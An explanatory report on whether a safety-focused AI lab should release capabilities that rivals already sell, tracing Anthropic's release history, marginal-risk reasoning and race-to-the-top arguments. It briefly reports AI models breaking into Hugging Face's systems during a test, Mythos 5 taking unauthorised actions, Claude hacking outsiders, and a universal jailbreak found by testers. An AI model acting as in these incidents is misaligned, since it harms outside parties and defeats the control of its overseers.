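# Should a safety-focused AI lab release capabilities that competitors have already released?

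## What counts as the frontier, a release and a matched capability

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, release stronger ones every few months. Some of these companies also think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The best known is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Such a company must repeatedly decide whether to sell a new ability it has ready when a rival already sells the same one. Customers can buy the ability elsewhere if the company holds back, but selling it would add a second supplier of something the company considers risky.

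Anthropic faced almost exactly this choice in the spring of 2026, and whether a rival had already matched its model depended on what "matched" meant. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. By the middle of May OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was selling its GPT-5.5 model to anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested both models on hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the hardest stand-alone tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. The Decoder took this as a sign that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's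 review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at one half of a hacker's job.

### The released and the unreleased frontier

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability reached so far. The word is ambiguous because developers finish models before they sell them, and never sell some of them. The released frontier is the best a customer can get today, and the unreleased frontier is the best that exists anywhere, including on a company's own servers.

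In late 2026, the best models labs have built are more capable than the best models they sell, mostly because labs do not sell every model as soon as it is ready. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

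So a promise not to push the frontier can refer to released models or to unreleased ones. A lab could sell nothing stronger than its rivals' products while training the strongest model in the world for its own use. Outsiders would see only that its released models were not ahead.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four broader forms are enough for this report, and the most useful difference between them is how much a lab can take back afterwards.

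Internal use is the easiest to reverse, since the lab can switch the model off at any time. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Staff often run an internal model with fewer safeguards (the refusals, filters and account checks that limit harm), and they may let it write code on company systems or start training runs. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of public products, because a model that helps to design its successor affects what the company sells next year, and how soon. The lab keeps that progress even if it withdraws the model.

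With a limited release, the lab gives access to organisations or users it has picked. It knows who they are and can cut them off. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. A limited release can also be a first step. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI handled its GLM-5.3 model: vetted security partners tested it first, a wider group of customers came next, and only then did Z.AI publish the model itself. (Z.AI staff co-wrote the framework, so this is a company's account of its own conduct.)

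A general release opens the model to any customer, through an app or a programming interface that lets other software call it. The model still runs on machines the lab controls, so the lab can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten a filter for everyone at once, or withdraw the model, though withdrawal would disrupt customers who have built on it. GPT-5.5 shows the value and limits of this control. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak in six hours, a way of prompting that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI could respond with several updates because it still hosted the model, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version held up.

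Publishing open weights means releasing the model file, which contains the numbers produced by training, and nobody can undo the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, explains that hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has saved the file can keep running and sharing it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Most people lack the skill for that, but as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can do it once and pass the altered version to everyone else. Theft would make a closed model close to open without any decision by the lab, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

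### What it takes to match a rival

A lab that says it is only matching what others offer may have matched a capability, a product feature or an overall test score, and these are easy to confuse.

A capability is something the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A feature is something the company builds around the model, such as web search, which it can add by connecting its chatbot to a search engine without improving the model. Features can still change the risk. Tse and colleagues note that filtering dangerous material out of the training data does not stop a model from using such material when a search tool supplies it.

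An overall score combines many tests into one number; Epoch AI's general index uses 39. Two models can get the same score even if one is better at programming and the other at biology, so a tie is weak evidence that a rival already offers a particular dangerous skill.

Even "hacking" is too broad a label. Epoch AI separates finding a weakness in a program from exploiting it, which means working out the exact inputs that make the program crash or run an attacker's code. An attacker needs to do both. The title of a May 2026 blog post, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, refers only to finding weaknesses, although AISI's exercises require models to find and exploit them.

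On exploitation, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Earlier comparisons missed this difference because some tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. In AISI's testing, the partners' version completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

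The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is much weaker. Reported vulnerabilities rose sharply after April, but so did spending on searching for them, and earlier models were already good at the task. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. One could fairly say that OpenAI had roughly matched Anthropic on one skill but not the other.

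Testers often measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, so two models with equal scores may give a criminal very different amounts of help once released. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, but warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in the public product.

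### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose a village has one shop that sells fireworks, and a second shop is thinking of stocking the same rockets. Say the second shop's rockets would injure ten people a year. That is their absolute risk: the expected harm from the product, whatever else is on the market. But if the second shop sold none, most of its customers would walk down the road to the first, and nine of the ten injuries would happen anyway. The marginal risk is the remaining one. In general:

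marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The extra injury might come from lower prices, a more convenient location or a shopkeeper who never checks ages. The second shop can also reduce injury if it is careful and draws customers away from a careless one.

The marginal risk of a release depends on the type of harm and on the baseline, the set of products or systems already available for comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for hacking and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Its judgment about hacking applied to the models of that time. By June 2026, Epoch AI thought that wide access to Mythos-level skills would probably force defenders to patch their software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

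Small increases in harm also add up. If ten more shops open and each causes one injury a year, the village has ten more injuries a year, though no single shop caused more than one. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about successive AI releases, each of which may look acceptable on its own.

### Safety frameworks

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. A typical framework consists mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will guard the model file more closely and add monitoring and controls before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted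 twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Companies first adopted frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

The frameworks also need a baseline. The version of OpenAI's framework current at that time measured a model's help to novice weapon-makers against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release cannot change the baseline.

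### Four cases and four positions

How much a release adds depends heavily on who else already offers the capability. Four cases cover most of the ground:

- The capability is new to the world. Anthropic would have been in this case had it put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026.
- One rival offers it. This was Anthropic's situation in May, for anyone who accepts that GPT-5.5 was a match.
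- Several rivals offer it. Web search in a chatbot is a plain example, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have it.
- It is available as open weights, so no company can withdraw it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the first open-weight model to equal Mythos 5, Anthropic's slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on a new set of hacking tests. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI published its weights in November 2026.

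Capabilities tend to move down this list. In April, Anthropic gave only chosen partners access to a model with a certain level of hacking skill. About seven months later, a model that was free to download matched that level on those tests. This fits the estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared GLM-5.3 with the best closed models.

A follower is a lab that releases a capability after a rival has done so. The release lag is the time between the first general release of a capability and a rival's general release of a comparable one, so limited releases do not count. By this measure, OpenAI was first to sell hacking skill roughly equal to that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had built and announced its model earlier. If Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to everyone in May, it would have been the follower.

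People hold four main positions on what a safety-focused lab should do in these cases. Some say it should stay behind the released frontier and sell only what others already sell. Others want it to lead, because a careful leader can push its rivals into better safety practices, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. A third group would permit any release whose marginal risk is small, regardless of who released the capability first. The last group thinks a lab should judge each release by its absolute risk, and that a rival selling something dangerous does not justify selling it too.

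## The case for staying behind the frontier and following

People who think a safety-focused lab should follow its competitors want it to train models as strong as anyone's, study them in private, and sell only what competitors already sell. The lab would then have models worth studying and income to fund the research, and rivals wouldn't learn from its launches that a new kind of product is possible.

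Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) makes the fullest argument for working on strong models at all. It argues that many of the most serious safety problems may only arise in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also require a capable model, such as debate, in which AI models argue against each other in front of a judge. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need the model itself to examine its inner workings or retrain it.

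Strong models are also expensive. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of training Claude 3 between $30 million and $300 million and expected frontier models trained in 2024 to cost about $1 billion each. Few donors could pay that, so the lab has to sell something, though it doesn't have to do so before its competitors.

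These arguments favour following only if most of the harmful acceleration of AI comes from releasing a capability first. The best evidence that it does is the history of ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao, researchers at Google and Meta pressed for more computing power after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, but their executives did little until ChatGPT arrived in November 2022. Google then declared a "code red", and Meta and the large Chinese companies changed course too.

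Suppose a lab finishes a chatbot in January and a rival is due to launch a similar one in July. If the lab launches in January, investors and competitors learn six months early that such a product works and that people want it. If it waits until after the rival's launch, they learn this from the rival in July and learn little more when the lab launches a few weeks later. The lab's entry may still push the rival to hurry, but that is a separate dispute. Waiting also gives the lab six months to study the model before releasing it.

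### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic followed this approach once, and it was costly. Anthropic wrote in a 2023 essay that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. By the following March, Anthropic had begun offering Claude to customers, explaining that "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was now smaller.

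Anthropic said that the gap between Claude and public systems was smaller, not that it had closed. It was explaining why it was careful about showing off frontier capabilities, so the remark most naturally means that Claude had been well ahead of public systems and was now only a little ahead. Under a strict policy of following, Anthropic would have waited until Claude had no lead.

The passage also describes one decision about one model, with no promise about the next. For future models, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments that outsiders could check, under which it would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Those commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the essay also included a general aim that sounds much closer to following. Anthropic said it must make "every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment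 of dangerous technology. Many readers in 2023 took the two passages together as a policy of restraint, which was a reasonable reading.

In a 2024 interview with Perrigo, Amodei compared the 2022 decision to wait to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has an incentive to betray the other. He thought waiting had probably been right, but "not totally clear-cut", because a race began anyway. Perrigo judged that the delay had probably cost the company billions of dollars.

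Amodei gave a fuller version on an Indian podcast in February 2026. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He reasoned that once a competitor had launched, the race had started and Anthropic could release its own model. He thought the world had "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

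A few months is about right for the length of the delay. Perrigo places the decision in the summer of 2022, roughly three months before ChatGPT, and counting from the spring gives perhaps seven. It is harder to say whether Claude would have set off the same frenzy, because Anthropic was then a company of about 50 people that few outside the field had heard of. The episode shows that a follower has little control over how long a pause lasts. Anthropic waited for as long as OpenAI took to launch, and with several rivals the wait would end when the first of them launched.

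### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of three models, on 4 March 2024. In the launch post, it claimed that the largest, Opus, beat its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also hypothesised that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes, which is close to the race-to-the-top argument for leading.

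This surprised people who had understood that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the frontier, including Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic funder. By his account, Amodei had left him believing that the company had a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's original message is no longer public, so the wording comes from people who quoted it.

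Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, then gave a similar but more detailed account, based on a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. Branwen had understood that Anthropic would spend heavily on training and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. It would give the public only "second-best models", and would wait for someone else to move before catching up. Branwen thought the next two releases fitted this plan, since Claude 2 was still clearly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

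The two accounts support each other less than they seem to. Branwen acknowledged speaking up after Moskovitz, whose account may have influenced Branwen's memory. But Branwen gave details that Moskovitz had not, and other people recalled hearing similar things from staff or people close to the company, though usually without specifics.

Amodei's public remarks from those years were milder. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, he said that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations', and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter, and that afterwards it had done a lot "to stay on the frontier". A company that said these things could release a model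 as capable as GPT-4 a year after GPT-4 came out without contradicting itself, though it would have more trouble explaining a claim to lead.

Critics also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Some concluded that Amodei had told funders who cared about safety one thing and commercial investors another. Branwen disagreed, arguing that both messages could have been true because a lab could build a lead that newcomers couldn't close while keeping its best models off the market. That is possible, but it would be odd to ask investors to fund models that the lab planned to keep off the market.

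#### No promise, or no breach

Anthropic's defenders had two replies, and they don't sit comfortably together.

Some said that Anthropic had never promised to stay behind the frontier. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, recalled that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before he joined and had never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He had heard something vaguer, that it would think carefully about when to release and improve capabilities only for the sake of safety work. Hubinger attributed the belief in a firm commitment to honest miscommunication, with the message changing as people repeated it. Other employees later said that staying behind had been a real priority for a time, but never a policy.

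Others said that Claude 3 had hardly advanced anything. Its published margins over GPT-4 were thin. Understanding AI's *Claude 3*, a newsletter's hands-on review, gives Opus 86.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Anthropic had also taken most of its GPT-4 figures from the original version, which was by then a year old. It acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo, and when outsiders compared the published numbers, GPT-4 Turbo was ahead on every test that both models had taken. Opus did very well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and might have beaten GPT-4 Turbo there, but nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo score for it. GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher, by 31.0 to 27.3, on a new test that one person built from 267 word puzzles.

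Some people thought the advance was larger. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison (2024) called it "a really big deal" that any model had consistently beaten GPT-4, because none had done so before. Early users often preferred Opus, and some expected to switch to it from ChatGPT.

Anthropic's supporters could argue that Claude 3 was not ahead, but they would have to set aside what Anthropic was telling customers. Claude 3 moved the released frontier if the advertising was accurate, and even if it was exaggerated, Anthropic was still telling the whole industry that it had taken the lead. Rivals respond to what they believe about each other.

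#### Four versions of one rule

The word "commitment" covered several different things in this argument, and whether Anthropic broke its word depends on which one it gave.

| The rule | How anyone knows of it | Did Claude 3 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a model back while it is far ahead of public systems | Anthropic's 2023 essay, about one past model | No, it was not far ahead |
| Never meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch | Moskovitz's account of what Amodei told him | Depends on "meaningfully" |
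| Release only second-best models | Branwen's account of a 2022 conversation | Yes by Anthropic's own comparison, no against GPT-4 Turbo |
| Think carefully about when to release | Hubinger's recollection of the company's strategy | No |

Only the version in the essay is documented, and it describes what the company had done. The other three are reports of private conversations. Any account of Amodei's motive is inference. He may have changed his mind after ChatGPT, spoken imprecisely, or let a misunderstanding stand because it brought in money and recruits.

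Amodei probably did describe following as the plan in 2022. Two people who spoke to him came away believing this, Anthropic was following at the time, and his public remarks pointed to the same plan. The evidence that he presented it as binding is much weaker and rests mainly on Moskovitz's account. Even on the most charitable reading, an early funder misunderstood a central part of the company's strategy, and Anthropic was slow to correct the misunderstanding once the dispute became public.

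### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and after

The argument that Anthropic had barely moved the frontier held for about three months, until the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. According to the announcement, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), the new model solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus, and ran twice as fast. In the accompanying *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, Anthropic claimed new records in science, general knowledge and programming. This time few people disputed that the frontier of released models had moved.

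Around then, an outsider asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The outsider reported that the company said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. This is again one side's account of a private exchange. If accurate, it means Anthropic rejected both the supposed rule and the excuse its supporters had made for it in March.

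Later that year Anthropic went first with a new capability. It let developers direct Claude to operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic advertised Claude as the first frontier model to offer this in public, whereas a lab with a policy of following would have waited for OpenAI or Google. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, found the feature both exciting and terrifying, and thought it "weird for Anthropic to be the ones doing it first".

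In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as having spent the winter and spring "conquering the frontier". Amodei's podcast remarks in February 2026 are the closest thing to a final official statement on following. NDTV quotes him calling the 2022 situation a "one-time overhang", a brief period when Anthropic had an advantage it could choose not to use. On that view, the reason for waiting disappeared when ChatGPT launched. Anthropic also did not make the general sale of Mythos Preview conditional on a rival's launch.

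Anthropic, then, does not follow and says it never promised to. That doesn't settle whether a safety-focused lab ought to.

### Deciding who is behind

To stay behind the frontier, a lab has to know where the frontier is, and Claude 3 shows how debatable that can be. Opus was ahead of the GPT-4 of March 2023 and probably behind the GPT-4 of early 2024, leading on some tests and trailing on others. Anthropic was already ahead in one respect with Claude 2, which could read much longer documents than any other good model on the market, even though it was generally considered a follower's product.

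Price and speed raise the same difficulty. Willison lists Claude 3 Opus at $15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3. Even if Sonnet had been no smarter than Opus, many customers could have afforded to use it for tasks that were too expensive with Opus, and a rival would have noticed the effect on its own sales.

ChatGPT is the hardest case for any measure of whether a lab is following the frontier. Its model was close to ones that OpenAI was already selling to developers, and it would have counted as a modest update on most capability tests. Yet its release set off the race that Anthropic had been trying to avoid. A lab that watched only benchmark scores could have launched ChatGPT and believed it was still following.

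A defender of following can answer that the rule needs only a fairly crude margin. The lab could name its tests in advance, compare its model with the newest version of each rival model on general sale, and release only when at least one rival is clearly ahead on nearly all of them. It could treat a new kind of product, such as a chatbot for the public or a model that controls a computer, as a first release regardless of its scores. Under that rule, Claude 3 would probably have been a borderline case, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and computer use would clearly have failed. The lab would sometimes wait unnecessarily, a drawback that followers have already accepted.

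This seems a good enough answer for general progress. But overall scores can hide a lead in one harmful skill, so a follower would need to repeat the comparison for each harmful skill.

### Training at the frontier without selling there

To match every rival launch within weeks, a lab must already have a comparable model nearly finished. It therefore buys the same chips, competes for the same researchers and seeks as much investment as a lab that aims to lead. Its staff can also spread what they know to rivals when they change jobs or talk to friends elsewhere. Critics say such a lab is still racing, even though it releases its models later.

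Anthropic's founders had some experience with such a plan. Hao reports that in 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. The result was GPT-3. By June 2020, while Amodei was still there, OpenAI had published a description of how it built the model and was selling access to it. A research team that trains a model ahead of everyone else may not be able to keep it off the market for long, particularly once the company needs money.

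Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 is fair evidence that training alone does not start a race. Claude existed for months before ChatGPT, and Amodei says that "a couple of other companies" could also see how powerful such models were. Yet there was little racing until one of them released a chatbot to the public. If rivals react mainly to products, a lab does much less harm by training a model and holding it back than by selling it.

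That reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Anthropic says it used the first Claude for safety research, but labs now use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a lab can speed up AI development without selling anything. To be consistent, a follower would have to limit this internal use as well, which would make it harder to keep up with rivals that did not.

The lab could instead fall a little behind in training too. Anthropic's essay rules this out less firmly than people tend to assume. The company objected to safety researchers working only on systems "far behind the frontier", and a six-month-old model is not obviously far behind. Researchers can probably study many safety questions, such as how to look inside a network or tell whether a model is lying, without the newest model. Some questions do require it, and if capabilities are improving quickly, a lab six months behind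 may miss the behaviour that matters most. The lab would also have less to sell. But anyone worried mainly about the pace of AI should probably prefer this version of following to the one Branwen described, because it slows the lab's training as well as its sales.

### A rule nobody wrote down

An implied commitment is hard to enforce because each listener remembers a different one. Moskovitz heard that Anthropic would limit launches that "meaningfully" advanced the frontier, while Branwen heard that it would keep its best models internal. When Claude 3 came out, neither could point to a written commitment, and Anthropic's staff could say in good faith that they had never heard of such a rule. By then, people had given the company money, recommended it to friends or gone to work there partly because they thought it would hold back on releases.

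One reply is that a company's actions can count for more than what it writes. Anthropic gave up a great deal of money in 2022 without having promised to, which showed that it took the dangers of the race seriously. This is a reason to trust the people who made that decision in those circumstances, but outsiders can't infer from it what those people will do two years later, with ten times as many employees and billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

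Another reply is that no commercial company could make such a promise in writing, because it would be telling investors that it never intends to have the best product. Some observers thought in 2024 that anyone who had believed the commitment was naive for this reason. They may be right about the psychology, but if so, they are conceding that following won't work as a policy, since a rule that companies can keep only while nobody is counting on it won't hold when commercial pressure is greatest.

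The better answer is for a lab to make a narrower promise in writing. It could promise not to put a model on general sale while that model is ahead of every rival on a published list of tests, and to give public notice and reasons before departing from that. The promise would probably not be legally enforceable, and the company could still drop it, but it would have to do so publicly and on a particular date. Funders and employees could then decide how to respond. In March 2024 they had to work out from an advertisement whether the policy had changed, or whether there had ever been one.

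A public rule would also reach the competitors whose behaviour it is meant to change. Part of the appeal of following is that rivals can take more time over safety if they don't fear being overtaken. An assurance that Amodei gave privately to an investor could not reassure OpenAI. If Anthropic wanted its competitors to slow down, it needed to tell them that it would not pass them, in terms clear enough that they would notice if it broke its word.

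## The case for leading in order to raise standards

Anthropic's leaders think a careful company at the front of the field can set norms, attract the best researchers, speak to lawmakers with authority and push competitors to adopt safer habits. They want to change how their rivals behave, whereas a lab that follows its rivals hopes to avoid provoking them. On this view, a safety-focused lab should at least match what its rivals already sell, because weaker products would leave it with less influence.

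Leading in order to raise standards across the industry is called the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he thinks that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that they match its responsible practices because they compete for the same staff, and that its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. He adds that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

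### Recruits, customers and lawmakers

Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Whenever one of them accepts an offer, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

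Suppose a lab lets outside testers examine every model before launch, and ten sought-after engineers a year pick it over a rival for that reason. If losing those engineers hurts the rival more than admitting testers would, the rival will admit testers, even if none of its leaders care about safety. The first lab then needs another practice to set it apart.

This is believable, but Amodei's evidence for it is thin. He doesn't say what X was or which company took it up, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may cite X to fit in at Anthropic. The rival would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

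The arguments so far don't require the lab to be in first place. Amodei wants to lead because a leader can pull others upward "with more force", but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. He doesn't estimate how much influence a lab gains by leading, or how much its lead speeds up the field.

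Some of these routes also depend on sales much more than others. A lab can publish a safety technique without selling the model it tested the technique on, and many researchers would join for the chance to work on strong internal models. But a bank that wants a carefully audited AI agent can't reward a lab for its audits if the lab has no agent to sell. Political influence probably depends on sales too. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

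So the argument gives a lab good reason to match the capabilities that customers would leave to get elsewhere. It gives much less reason to match a dangerous skill that few customers want. The two can be hard to separate, though, because a model that is good at writing software also tends to be good at exploiting flaws in it.

### What rivals copied

If the theory is right, rivals should adopt the leading lab's practices, and should do so before laws or scandals push them into it.

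Safety frameworks are the best-known example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The timing fits a race to the top, but METR, a non-profit, introduced the idea in 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. Anthropic's influence is most plausible in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI published within three months. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the summit, and governments were already involved by the time most of the other companies published theirs.

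The copied frameworks also vary in substance. Nine of the twelve in METR's count set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must act, but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. A framework without thresholds doesn't clearly define when the company must act, so more rivals have copied the practice of publishing a framework than the commitment to act at a set threshold.

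Law is a competing explanation for higher standards, but influencing the law is also one way a leader can raise them. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, the Californian law that now makes large developers publish a framework, and that it argued for a stronger version when supporting regulation was politically risky. If so, Anthropic first adopted a practice voluntarily and then helped make it compulsory for its competitors. That is a success for the theory, though it is unclear how much of Anthropic's influence came from having the best models and how much from being a large Californian company that wanted regulation.

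#### Restricted release

Leading labs have had less success in getting rivals to hold back dangerous models. When Anthropic was in the lead, it limited the release of Mythos Preview. This restraint was conspicuous and expensive, but OpenAI, its closest rival, did not copy it. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.5 needed less caution because it was less able to exploit the flaws it found.

OpenAI later split a model into restricted tiers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because US officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. Export controls had already taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks. The government imposed this approach on OpenAI, so the similarity between the two companies' release policies doesn't show that Anthropic had persuaded OpenAI to adopt it.

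#### Training pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. OpenAI disclosed its pause first, after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. It did so after two incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI.

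The incidents are enough to explain both pauses, but staff pressure may also have contributed. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan quotes a commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter and hoped that companies would act before an incident next time.

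None of this looks like a leader raising its rivals' standards. If either company set an example by going public, it was OpenAI. Nolan did see the two labs competing to appear more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. That is a kind of race to the top, but it began with a frightening breach at the company with the weaker reputation for caution. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

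#### Embedded evaluators

The best example for Amodei's case came on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have access like an employee's and would check whether the company kept its safety promises.

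Altman replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him calling the commitment "a great idea" and adding that "we will do the same". A rival had copied a named practice within hours and credited the company that proposed it. The recent breach surely made OpenAI more receptive, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion there for weeks, but the specific promise seems to have come from Anthropic's example.

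Promises are easy to make, but Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, now advocated similar steps across the industry. Any company that admits evaluators from now on may therefore be responding to the White House rather than following Anthropic. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, which a voluntary evaluator can't.

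Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI to adopt its safety framework and make its promise about evaluators sooner. It did not persuade OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.5, and it wasn't needed for the training pauses. Rivals copied the practices that let them keep selling their models. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

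### Amodei's exchange with Nathan Calvin

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate who investigates AI companies, in effect asked what kind of company Anthropic was. The question was prompted by a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done. Four were signs that it was pressing ahead: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two concerned its safety rules. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and Anthropic had added a second, weaker framework that put no binding limits on internal use. The last three were things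 it had said to or about the government. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord.

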